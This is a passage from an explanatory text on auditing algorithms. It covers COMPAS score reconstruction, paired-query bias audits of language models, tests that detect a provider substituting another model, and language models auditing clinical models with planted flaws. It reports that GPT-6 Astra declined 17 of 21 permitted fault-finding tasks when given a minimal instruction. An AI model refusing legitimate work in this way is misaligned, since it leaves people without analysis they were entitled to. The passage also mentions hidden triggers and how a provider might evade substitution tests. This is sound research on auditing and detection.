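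"Not necessarily" is justified, but "weak" is less certain, because a sizeable difference between groups may change the error only slightly. Suppose the file had two equally large groups, alike in the other inputs, whose remainders differed by 0.22 on average. Leaving group out of the linear model would raise its error from 0.562 to 0.573, exactly the change that Rudin and colleagues report. A difference of 0.22 is as much as a person under 33 would gain by being four years younger. The actual file has more than two racial groups of unequal size, so this is only a rough guide, but the error figures alone do not show that the remaining difference is negligible.

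If there is such a difference, it could easily come from the missing subscales. One questionnaire item asks how hard it is for the person to find a job paying more than the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues expect the answers on work and drugs to be closely correlated with race. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether two defendants with similar records in the file also had similar inputs to COMPAS.

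The same study found some oddly low scores that missing inputs do not explain as easily. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. Missing inputs cannot account for this if they can only raise a score. Rudin and colleagues suspect that somebody entered his details incorrectly or left them out, but could not confirm it.

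### The company's response

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote in a published reply that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). They take it to mean that COMPAS may well transform age, as they had proposed. That is a fair reading, but the company did not confirm their curve.

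Rudin and colleagues had argued that age has no further effect once they subtract the curve, because adding age to their models barely improved the predictions. Jackson and Mendoza also objected that the models without age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age, so the comparison was weaker than it looked. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had found no effect of age at first arrest on its own.

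The other objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with arrests, the plot of the remainder against criminal history had a somewhat clearer minimum. The original article's conclusion that the general score depended only weakly on criminal history may therefore have come partly from counting charges instead of arrests.

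The company had also complained about the common claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, states that the vast majority of the 137 items assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137.

### What the questionnaire answers would settle

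All three analyses suggest that age strongly affects COMPAS scores. Tan's and Rudin's analyses also make it very likely that the score depends on information missing from the public file. Within ProPublica's broad age bands, Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories. Rudin and colleagues reproduced that result with ProPublica's form of regression and disputed only what it means. The difference could come from age differences within each band, answers about work and drugs, errors in the data, or a mixture of these. The existing surrogates cannot show how much each contributes.

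An auditor with the questionnaire answers could do much better. COMPAS is a computer program, so the same inputs should always give the same raw score, and a correct reconstruction should match every score apart from rounding and data errors. If the formula is additive, as the guide implies, the auditor could then split the gap between two groups exactly:

gap in average raw score = sum over all inputs of (average contribution in one group − average contribution in the other)

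This would show, for example, whether most of the gap came from age or from answers about employment, but not whether a court should hold someone's trouble finding work against them.

Such an audit may be possible without Northpointe publishing its formula. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency that uses COMPAS already has full access to the risk variables and the scoring process. If so, a county could check its own scores, or give an independent auditor the answers with the names removed. Defendants don't have this access. Rudin and colleagues point out that in Wisconsin, the reports that judges receive before sentencing disclose only that the calculation is proprietary.

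## Audits of live systems by repeated queries

If a live system accepts queries, an auditor can submit two inputs that differ in only one respect, compare the outputs, and repeat the test later to see whether the system has changed. The researchers who argued over COMPAS could not run such a test on two defendant profiles that differed only in age, or only in answers about work.

### Changing one attribute at a time

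In a paired-query audit, the auditor submits each input twice with one attribute changed and compares the replies. If they consistently differ, the attribute must be the cause, because everything else is the same. Pairing also saves queries. Suppose switching the group field on the lender's form from A to B turns an approval into a refusal for 5% of applicants and never does the reverse. Estimating this effect to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 pairs, whereas submitting different people under each label, with approval rates of 60% and 55%, would take about 4,700 people per label.

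This design detects direct use of an attribute but misses use through correlated inputs, as with the health-care score that had no input for race. Adler, Falk and colleagues call this indirect influence in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016). Their example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes closely linked to it. The auditor can test the postcode with pairs too, but she has to think of it first, and many other inputs may each carry a little information about a person's group.

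Adler and colleagues therefore alter all the other inputs until none of them predicts the attribute, changing the data as little as possible. Suppose the 30th percentile of income is $50,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B. The auditor changes the income of applicants at that percentile in both groups to $40,000. Once she has done this at every percentile, incomes have the same distribution in both groups. She treats the other inputs similarly, submits the altered applications and counts how many decisions change.

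An earlier method, which shuffles inputs at random, found that sex and race had no influence on a decision tree that predicted income from census data. Obscuring sex in the way Adler and colleagues propose changed 13% of the tree's predictions, and obscuring race changed 8%. These figures do not measure discrimination, because the procedure also removes differences that a lender may have good reason to consider, such as differences in income. The procedure can also leave some influence behind, because it treats one input at a time and a combination of altered inputs may still reveal a person's sex or race.

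### When the same question gets different answers

If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, one pair of inputs with different decisions proves that the change between them affected the decision. Language models' replies usually vary, so a single pair proves very little. Suppose a model approves an application 62% of the time under one name and 58% of the time under another. With 25 replies to each version, the margin of error on the difference is 27 points. Reducing the margin to 4 points, the size of the difference itself, takes about 1,150 replies to each version.

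Prompts often have no field for sex or ethnic origin, so auditors use names to signal them, though a name may also suggest age or social class. Repeating a query with the same two names makes the result more precise only for those names. To learn how a model treats French names in general, an auditor needs to test more French names.

### Three rounds of investment decisions

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each prompt contained a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, and the model had to decide whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini used 36 names, three for each gender in six groups by origin. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua served as elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology as the others. Every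 name appeared with every university, which made 216 profiles, and each model judged each profile 25 times per pitch. The three rounds covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic and took 248,400 calls.

Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in every round. In September 2025 the average difference ranged from about €17,000 to €32,000, depending on the model. Women also received more than men in every run on the main pitch, though usually by a smaller margin. In October 2026 six models each judged six pitches, and the advantage for elite universities was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

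Facchini wanted to find out whether an audit from 2025 still described the models a year later. Facchini does not call the premium for an elite degree unfair, since a fund may have reasons to value one.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name in September 2026. The date in the name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, marks a fixed version, and Facchini's prompts were byte-for-byte identical. The table gives some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations.

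| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university against other | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman against man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name against white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university against US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university against US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini tested nine such effects together. If nothing had changed over the year, differences this large would arise about 0.5% of the time. The evidence that any single effect changed is weaker. The elite premium and the French premium show clear changes in a test that treats the 36 names as fixed. In a stricter test of whether the result would hold for other names, no single change remains significant after correction for testing nine effects. No effect changed detectably between September and October 2026.

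In 2025 Facchini's software did not save the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 produced the first set of replies is the code that sent the requests. Even if it did, the replies cannot show whether OpenAI changed how it runs the model or replaced the model behind the name.

Some models also vary considerably over short periods. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations in five weeks, but within the September run alone it had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini attributes this to instability rather than to a change by the provider. Each model was retested only once, so it is hard to know how much variation is normal.

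### What the successors kept

Companies that had used the other three models had to replace them. Facchini compared each original with the successor its provider offered. The table shows the elite premium as an average amount, counting refusals as zero, and in standard deviations.

| Provider | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 (0.37) | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (0.42) | €21,051 (0.41) |
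| DeepSeek | €31,421 (0.24) | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (0.23) | €19,691 (0.51) |

All the successor models kept the elite premium, but the overall pattern of effects differed from the original's in all four pairs. After correction for all the comparisons, the size of the premium changed significantly only for DeepSeek. The OpenAI models were run on the same day, but the models in each of the other pairs were run a year apart, so part of the difference in those pairs could come from something other than the new model.

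The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the successor model's amounts varied much less. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at funded start-ups would have reported an improvement.

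### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the providers' public documents. OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and Anthropic says it gives 60 days. Google states no minimum for stable versions. Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models, gives two to three weeks, or three days if it redirects requests to another model.

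Facchini could compare stated and actual notice periods for retiring a model in two cases. Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice, half of what they had stated. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, though large customers may have negotiated other terms.

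A provider can also answer requests for one model with another. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog but does not disclose it in the replies. In Facchini's audit, the elite premium was 0.41 standard deviations for the older model and 0.61 for the newer one. A yearly audit, as New York City requires for hiring tools, could therefore describe a model that has been unavailable for months. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a change.

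### Testing whether the model is the one named

Providers don't announce every change, so auditors have developed tests of a model's identity. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies from commercial interfaces with replies from a trusted copy of the same model. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then computes

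distance = average similarity within the interface's replies + average similarity within the copy's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the replies into two random sets and see how often the distance is at least as large. *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on checking providers, notes that the test needs only samples, so it works on interfaces that return only text.

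With about 250 replies from each source, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A difference does not prove that the provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose different temperatures (settings for how random the replies are), penalties for repeated words and default system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text). In that paper, an adapted version of the 2024 test that allowed for these choices had no chance of detecting a cheaper model that answered 10% of 200 requests.

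Their own method computes how surprising each reply is to a local copy of the advertised model:

*z* = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

The surprise of a word is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the copy gives it, and the surprise of a reply is the sum over its words. The method first fits one temperature to the whole batch, which accounts for most harmless differences in settings. It then counts the replies with *z* above 3. Across 26 apparently honest interfaces, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 simulated substitutions, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. But when the substitute was the previous release, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method detected nothing even with 400 requests.

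### Choosing the next prompt from earlier replies

An auditor who watches an interface continuously needs a test that stays valid however often she looks, as the betting tests for approval rates do. Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, applies the same idea to a model's identity. For every query, the auditor generates eight replies to the same prompt from her own copy of the advertised model. A scoring rule, fixed before she sees these nine replies, gives each one a positive number. In the simplest version, she multiplies her wealth by

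9 × score of the interface's reply / sum of all nine scores

If the interface serves the advertised model, its reply is one more draw from the same source as the other replies, and the factor that multiplies the auditor's wealth averages 1 under any scoring rule. If the interface's reply scores 2 and the others score 1 each, her wealth is multiplied by 1.8. As in the earlier betting tests, she raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 20.

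Bortolato prompted models for a colour, a number from 1 to 100, eight random digits or six coin flips. Models differ in how often they give each answer when asked for something random, so substituting another model changes the answer frequencies. The auditor favours prompts that have produced the most evidence so far, while still trying the others. This method needed up to 61% fewer queries than choosing prompts at random.

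In the tests, a substitute model answered either 30% of all queries or half of those about colours and numbers. A scoring rule trained beforehand on one suspected substitute typically raised an alarm after 23 to 50 queries, and rules that learned during the audit took 36 to 218. The trained rule did well even when the actual substitute was a different model from the one it was trained on. But it never raised an alarm when the interface served the advertised model at a lower temperature, which makes replies less random. The rules that learned during the audit detected this change after 78 to 130 queries. Whether it should count as a violation depends on what the provider promised, and *API-TAIL* treats a change of temperature as legitimate.

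*SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) uses similar bets to estimate what share of queries a cheaper model answers. It runs a separate betting game for each possible share and rules out a share if the wealth in its game gets too high. In a test with a true share of 10%, an ordinary 90% interval recomputed after every reply excluded the true share too often, while the *SLICE* method kept to its stated error rate.

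Both teams used real replies but simulated the substitution by mixing replies from two models. The models were also small. Bortolato's advertised model had 1.5 billion parameters and the other team's had 8 billion. The query counts are therefore a poor guide to how many queries an audit of a large commercial service would need. A provider trying to hide a substitution might also recognise requests for random digits and send them to the advertised model.

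### Models that nobody outside can copy

Most of these tests require running a local copy of the advertised model, which outsiders can't do with GPT-4.1 or Claude. They can instead compare new replies with old ones, which shows whether the model has changed but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model cheaply by using prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. Even a tiny change to the model can make it favour one of the words. To find these prompts, they set the temperature as low as possible, send many random inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial interfaces they tried, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that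 use only text. It is so sensitive that a change of hardware may set off an alarm, so the auditor still has to repeat the fairness audit to learn whether the bias has changed.

*KBF* (2026) uses stored answers to factual questions, many of them numerical. The auditor first retests the model against its own stored answers to set an allowed rate of mismatches. If that rate is 5% and she later sends 100 questions, ten or more mismatches would justify an alarm, because an unchanged model would produce that many less than 3% of the time.

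### The developer interface and the product

Facchini sent all the prompts through developer interfaces, without a system prompt. An investment fund would probably add its own instructions, and perhaps a search tool or a rule that refers decisions about large sums to a human. Any of these could enlarge or remove the premium. Facchini's results therefore describe the models as developers receive them. To learn how a particular fund treats founders, an auditor should send the pairs through the fund's own tool.

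The same applies to chatbots. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was given altered system prompts. An auditor who queried the underlying model through a developer interface could have missed all three. They also cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. When a fault affects only some requests, two auditors using the same model name on the same day may get different results.

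A provider can also change a system's filters without changing the model's weights. Facchini notes that Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter. Users might then get different replies, but checking the weights would not reveal the change.

### What to record

Someone who wants to check or repeat an audit later will need more than its averages. For each call, the auditor should save:

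- the exact prompt, including any system prompt
- the model name requested, the name returned, any version code and the company hosting the model
- the date, the time and the position of the call in the sequence
- the settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, and any that the interface refused
- the full reply, or the error message if the call failed

In Facchini's audit, the saved prompts ruled out a change in wording as the reason for GPT-4.1's new results, but the missing model names left doubt about which model had answered in 2025. Billing totals for the other three models roughly matched the length of the prompts, which partly made up for the missing names.

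Facchini also had 251 replies that did not follow the requested format. In one model's run, they were concentrated in certain hours and among certain kinds of founder, so discarding them would have biased the result. Because the full text was available, Facchini could recover every decision with a fixed rule. That rule should also be part of the record. Every model judged the six pitches in the same order, so differences between pitches could also be changes over time, and no record could solve this problem. Sending the calls in random order would have avoided it.

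The model name returned with each reply is useful, but the provider supplies it. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the returned name stayed the same. An auditor can get independent evidence by also saving replies to a fixed set of identity prompts on the day of the audit, while the model is still running. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, outsiders will be able to check claims about its behaviour only against saved replies.

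## Blinded tests in which the flaws were known

An audit of a deployed system can rarely show what it has missed, because nobody has a complete list of the system's faults. To find out what an audit misses, researchers can plant a fault in a model and ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to examine the model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) used planted flaws to test methods that show which inputs mattered most to a prediction. Participants failed to identify the defective models from these explanations and relied mostly on the models' predictions instead.

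In two studies from November 2026, the same pair of researchers used a language model as the auditor. One study used models of real stroke patients, and the other used networks trained on simulated patients.

### Thirty-two stroke models

For the stroke models described earlier, Liu and Yang used the public records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Each model had 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and loss of speech. They trained the models on patients who joined up to March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later.

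There were two outcomes to predict, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. For each, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and an explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves, one for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs). They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, by adding a fault δ to the log-odds:

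*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + δ(*x*)

Each copy had one of these flaws:

- **Under-predicted subgroup:** the log-odds fall by 1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, for example those who had taken aspirin before the stroke and have visible damage on a brain scan.
- **Reversed risk factor:** an established risk factor has the opposite effect, so that unconscious patients, for example, appear safer than alert ones.
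- **Implausible step:** the log-odds jump up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke, for example at 69 years.

A change of 1.0 is large. It turns a 50% risk into 73% or 27%.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and call a function that returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients it invented, but it could not see the model's weights or any files. Its task was to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of relationships that a doctor would not expect. The prompt did not mention planted flaws.

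Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the replies before the first run, and a program applied them. A review before the first run found that the tool's error messages would have broken the blinding by exposing the code that added the flaw, so they changed the messages. They also read the log of tool calls from these audits and found no attempt to look inside the tool.

For comparison, they wrote an audit script that uses queries but no language model. It searches for groups defined by up to three conditions, tests whether any established risk factor lowers the predicted risk, and finds the largest step in each continuous input.

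### One flaw from query to check

One of the flawed neural networks subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of death for women with hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field. They made up 8% of the training patients. To find such a flaw, an auditor can submit four versions of one patient. Suppose the network returns these log-odds:

| | No hemianopia | Hemianopia |
|---|---|---|
| Man | −1.5 | −1.1 |
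| Woman | −1.6 | −2.2 |

Hemianopia adds 0.4 to the man's log-odds. If it did the same for the woman, her log-odds would be −1.2, a 23% risk of death. The network gives her −2.2, a 10% risk, so her log-odds are 1.0 lower than expected. The difference could be specific to this patient, so the auditor repeats the test with other ages and symptoms. If the difference persists, the auditor reports a subgroup with the conditions "female" and "hemianopia" and a shift of −1.0.

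The judging program first compares the reported group with the planted one:

overlap = patients in both groups / patients in either group

The flaw counts as found if the overlap is at least 0.5 and the reported shift is −0.5 or lower. A report about women over 75 with hemianopia would count only if they made up at least half of all women with hemianopia. A report about everyone with hemianopia would not count if most of them were men.

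The program checks all other reports against the model itself. If a report describes a subgroup, the program approximates the model's log-odds as a sum of separate effects, one for each input, plus a term for that subgroup. The report passes if this term is at least 0.25 in the reported direction. For the planted subgroup, the term would be about −1.0.

Astra reported this subgroup in all three audits of the network, and the script found it too. The finding is true of the network, but it doesn't show that hemianopia protects women, because Liu and Yang made up the drop in risk.

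### How closely the surrogates matched

On the later patients, Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates fitted by a human analyst's method. Astra's surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, and the other surrogates differed by 0.186. For a patient with a risk near 50%, those differences are about 3 and 5 percentage points. Both sets of surrogates matched the neural networks least closely, with average differences of 0.269 for Astra's and 0.302 for the others.

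Astra's surrogates were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. The extra length probably explains part of their advantage. The analyst's surrogate allowed only two products of inputs, both involving age, so it could not represent any of the planted subgroups exactly. An analyst who used 128 terms might have done as well. A formula that long is useful for calculations, but a doctor could not understand it at a glance.

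As with the lender's parity gap, a surrogate can match the model closely without reproducing the flaw. Suppose the network's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.25 across patients. A surrogate that matched them exactly, except that it left out the drop of 1.0 among 8% of patients, would still have an R² of about 0.95.

### Flaws found and false reports

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). Its three audits of each model always agreed, so the evidence is closer to 23 successes in 24, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It missed one flaw all three times, the reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) in a logistic regression. That effect was the smallest of those reversed, at 0.29 in the clean model, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others.

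The script found all 24 flaws, and all 45 of its reports passed the check. Passing the check means little, because the script chose its reports using the same measures, with thresholds at least as strict.

Astra also reported many other problems, 1,132 in all. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed, when Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. After seeing this, they sorted the failures by whether the audited model did anything like what the report described:

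| Result | Reports | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but below the threshold of 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row describe small steps in the two kinds of model built from decision trees, which contain many such steps. The median size of the reported steps was 0.15, enough to raise a 50% risk to just under 54%, and one in eight was smaller than 0.05. The steps Astra reported were real, but the prompt had asked only for features that "a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected", and few reviewers would want steps that small corrected.

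Reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were the least reliable. Only 22 of the 113 that could be checked passed, and at least 21 of those 22 described planted reversals. So at most one report of a reversal that had not been planted was right about the model's average behaviour.

When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But it also listed problems in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. In those 21 audits, the first item passed the check only 6 times and was not in the model at all 11 times. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model has a serious fault therefore can't rely on the order of the list. It can have a program check each item on the model, using only queries and no data on patient outcomes. In this study, these checks would have cut the average list from about 12 items to between 4 and 5.

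Other automated auditors have also had trouble with healthy models. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to read the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. Claude identified the flaw in 16 of 18 faulty networks, but it cleared only two of five healthy ones without being forced to answer. It raised a false alarm on one of the others, and its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to detect hidden triggers in tiny networks from their weights. At the setting that caught 94% of one common type of trigger, it also flagged 20% of clean networks.

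### Weights, a calculator or predictions only

The interest in reading weights came from a recent paper, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify which game a small network played just by reading its 17,253 weights, and that it had repaired a language model with 0.8 billion weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the two experiments used different techniques, because Astra had read raw numbers in the first and written Python programs in the second.

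Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The inputs included ten invented laboratory values, so medical knowledge could not help. In some networks, each unit of one laboratory value above 6 added 0.9 to the log-odds of death. In others, two laboratory values raised the risk only when both were high. Some networks had no planted relationship.

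Astra got either the weights as text and no tools, a calculator loaded with the weights, or a calculator that could only request predictions. The table shows how often its surrogate included the planted relationship with the right sign and at least half the true size.

| Weights in the network | Weights as text, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
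| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With a calculator, Astra also succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of two other sizes, and it raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. When Astra had no tools, some of its surrogates for the 3,457-weight networks had a negative R², meaning they predicted worse than a constant.

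The same study included a fault that a network had learned from its data, which is closer to how many real faults arise. The simulated records left out deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients, as might happen if families took them home to die. A network trained on these records underestimated their log-odds of death by 1.6. With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three in which it had only the network's predictions. Without tools, it found the group in two of three runs but set the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Astra also raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on complete records. A script that tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions, with an optional age limit, found the group in under a second but also set the limit at 70. A second script, based on a decision tree, missed the group.

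### Why computation mattered more than the weights

The weights determine every prediction, so in principle they contain everything that queries could reveal. But computing one prediction takes roughly one multiplication per weight, about 350 for the smallest network in the table and 38,000 for the largest. Without a tool, Astra had to do this arithmetic in text. In the runs that failed, it wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the output changed around one typical patient, whose laboratory values were all 5. Its answer was correct for that patient, but a relationship that starts when a value reaches 6 is barely detectable there.

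An auditor with a prediction function can vary the laboratory value from 0 to 10 and see where the predicted risk begins to rise. This takes the same small number of queries regardless of how many weights the network has. Once Astra could do this, also having the weights brought no measurable improvement. The stroke study gave a similar result. For the two clean neural networks, the mean R² was 0.951 when the calculator also contained the weights and 0.947 with predictions only.

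The instructions also affected whether Astra attempted the tasks. When told only to "answer the user's request", it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a fault. One reason it gave was that nobody can say a group's risk is too low without defining what it should be. With a longer instruction to choose a sensible reference and continue, it declined none of 24. The change in instructions doesn't explain the calculator's advantage, because Astra succeeded in four of six runs under each instruction on the 3,457-weight networks without tools.

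Kabra and colleagues found a similar limit with their own language model. When they trained it to compute one block of a tiny network in a single step, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, which it could have reached by ignoring the block's weights. But the language model could simulate whole networks with 99% accuracy when ordinary code combined the intermediate results.

A language model that can't do the computation may guess from what it already knows. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles, but it gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of the CIFAR-10 outputs, Claude still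 grouped the right four outputs together, but it named them according to the usual order, so the names were wrong.

Astra did not seem to be guessing this way on the smallest simulated networks. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes the weights but not the predictions. Astra still found the same relationships at nearly the same strength.

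These results apply only to small networks with few inputs, where queries can cover most of what the network does. They also apply only to describing a network. Repairing one requires access to its weights, and even with a calculator, Astra's repairs were slightly less precise than those of a short script.

### From the model to patients

A model can contain a relationship that is false of patients, like the planted drop for women with hemianopia. The unplanted relationships in the clean stroke models were harder to judge, because the models had learned them from real patients and some could be discoveries. Astra listed 601 of these relationships that were not established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each one on the patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if a regression that adjusted for all 25 inputs gave it the predicted sign and a 95% interval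 that excluded zero.

| Source | Tested | Held in later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's unexpected relationships | 601 | 68 (11%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 35 (10%) |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 20 (6%) |
| Strongest candidates from a regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) |

If Astra had picked pairs at random, about 35 of its 601 relationships would have held. The scan, which searched the training data directly without a language model, did better partly because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang dropped every relationship that failed the same test on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. Astra's remaining list included 19 distinct relationships that held, 16 of which the scan had also found. Astra's own estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold.

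A flexible model learns some of the noise in its training data, and an accurate description of the model includes that noise. In the simulations, where the truth was known, Astra listed three to eight unexpected relationships for each network with no planted flaws. The networks had learned these relationships, and Astra gave their sizes correctly, but they did not hold among the simulated patients. Retraining doesn't reliably expose such errors. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients all contained a nonexistent interaction between two laboratory values.

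Testing on new patients is therefore essential, but the later stroke patients came from the same trial and had joined it by May 1996. Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska (2011) note in *The International Stroke Trial database* that background care was limited and that no patient received clot-dissolving drugs. A relationship that held in 1996 may not hold in a hospital that uses these drugs.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that research on interpretation often confuses auditing a model with learning about the world. They add that, without further assumptions, even interpretation aimed at learning about the world reveals only associations, which need not be causal. For example, if patients who had taken aspirin died more often, the reason might be the heart disease they took it for.

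The two goals can require different methods. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. One credits only inputs that the model uses, and the other also credits inputs correlated with them. The first worked better for showing loan applicants how to lower their predicted risk of default, and the second for finding which of 1,000 genes affected a simulated response to a drug.

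### Flaws that would be harder to find

Nearly all the planted flaws in the stroke study were large, and Astra missed the smallest reversal every time. This one flaw isn't enough to show how large a flaw must be for Astra to detect it. Researchers would have to plant the same flaw at several sizes to find out.

The flaws also affected many patients, at least 6% in every case but one. Nusrat and Nusrat tested a narrower flaw. They trained three of their radiotherapy networks to pass requests that should have gone to a physicist, but only if the request named a missing structure and the target volume was between 212 and 216 cc. With up to 150 queries, Claude found this trigger in one of the three networks, but it found a broader flaw in each of the five other faulty networks it tested this way. If a fifth of requests have a missing structure and volumes are spread evenly from 80 to 400 cc,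 there is a 69% chance that none of 150 random requests will set off the trigger.

Astra had a much larger query budget. It made a median of only 12 tool calls per audit, but each call could request predictions for a long list of invented patients, and the function returned exact log-odds. An auditor of a commercial lender might get 500 replies, each only "approved" or "refused".

The stroke models had 25 inputs, which can form 2,300 sets of three. With 500 inputs there would be more than 20 million sets, and trying them all would take far longer.

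The prompt also named the kinds of problem to look for, namely subgroups, wrong directions and steps. An earlier experiment with people suggests that such a warning could matter a great deal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They had 200 participants judge classifiers of dog breeds. None of the explanation methods helped participants detect the problem unless they had been warned about the signal, and even then only one method helped, and only when the signal was visible. Unlike Astra, the participants could not run their own experiments, so Astra might do better than they did without a warning.

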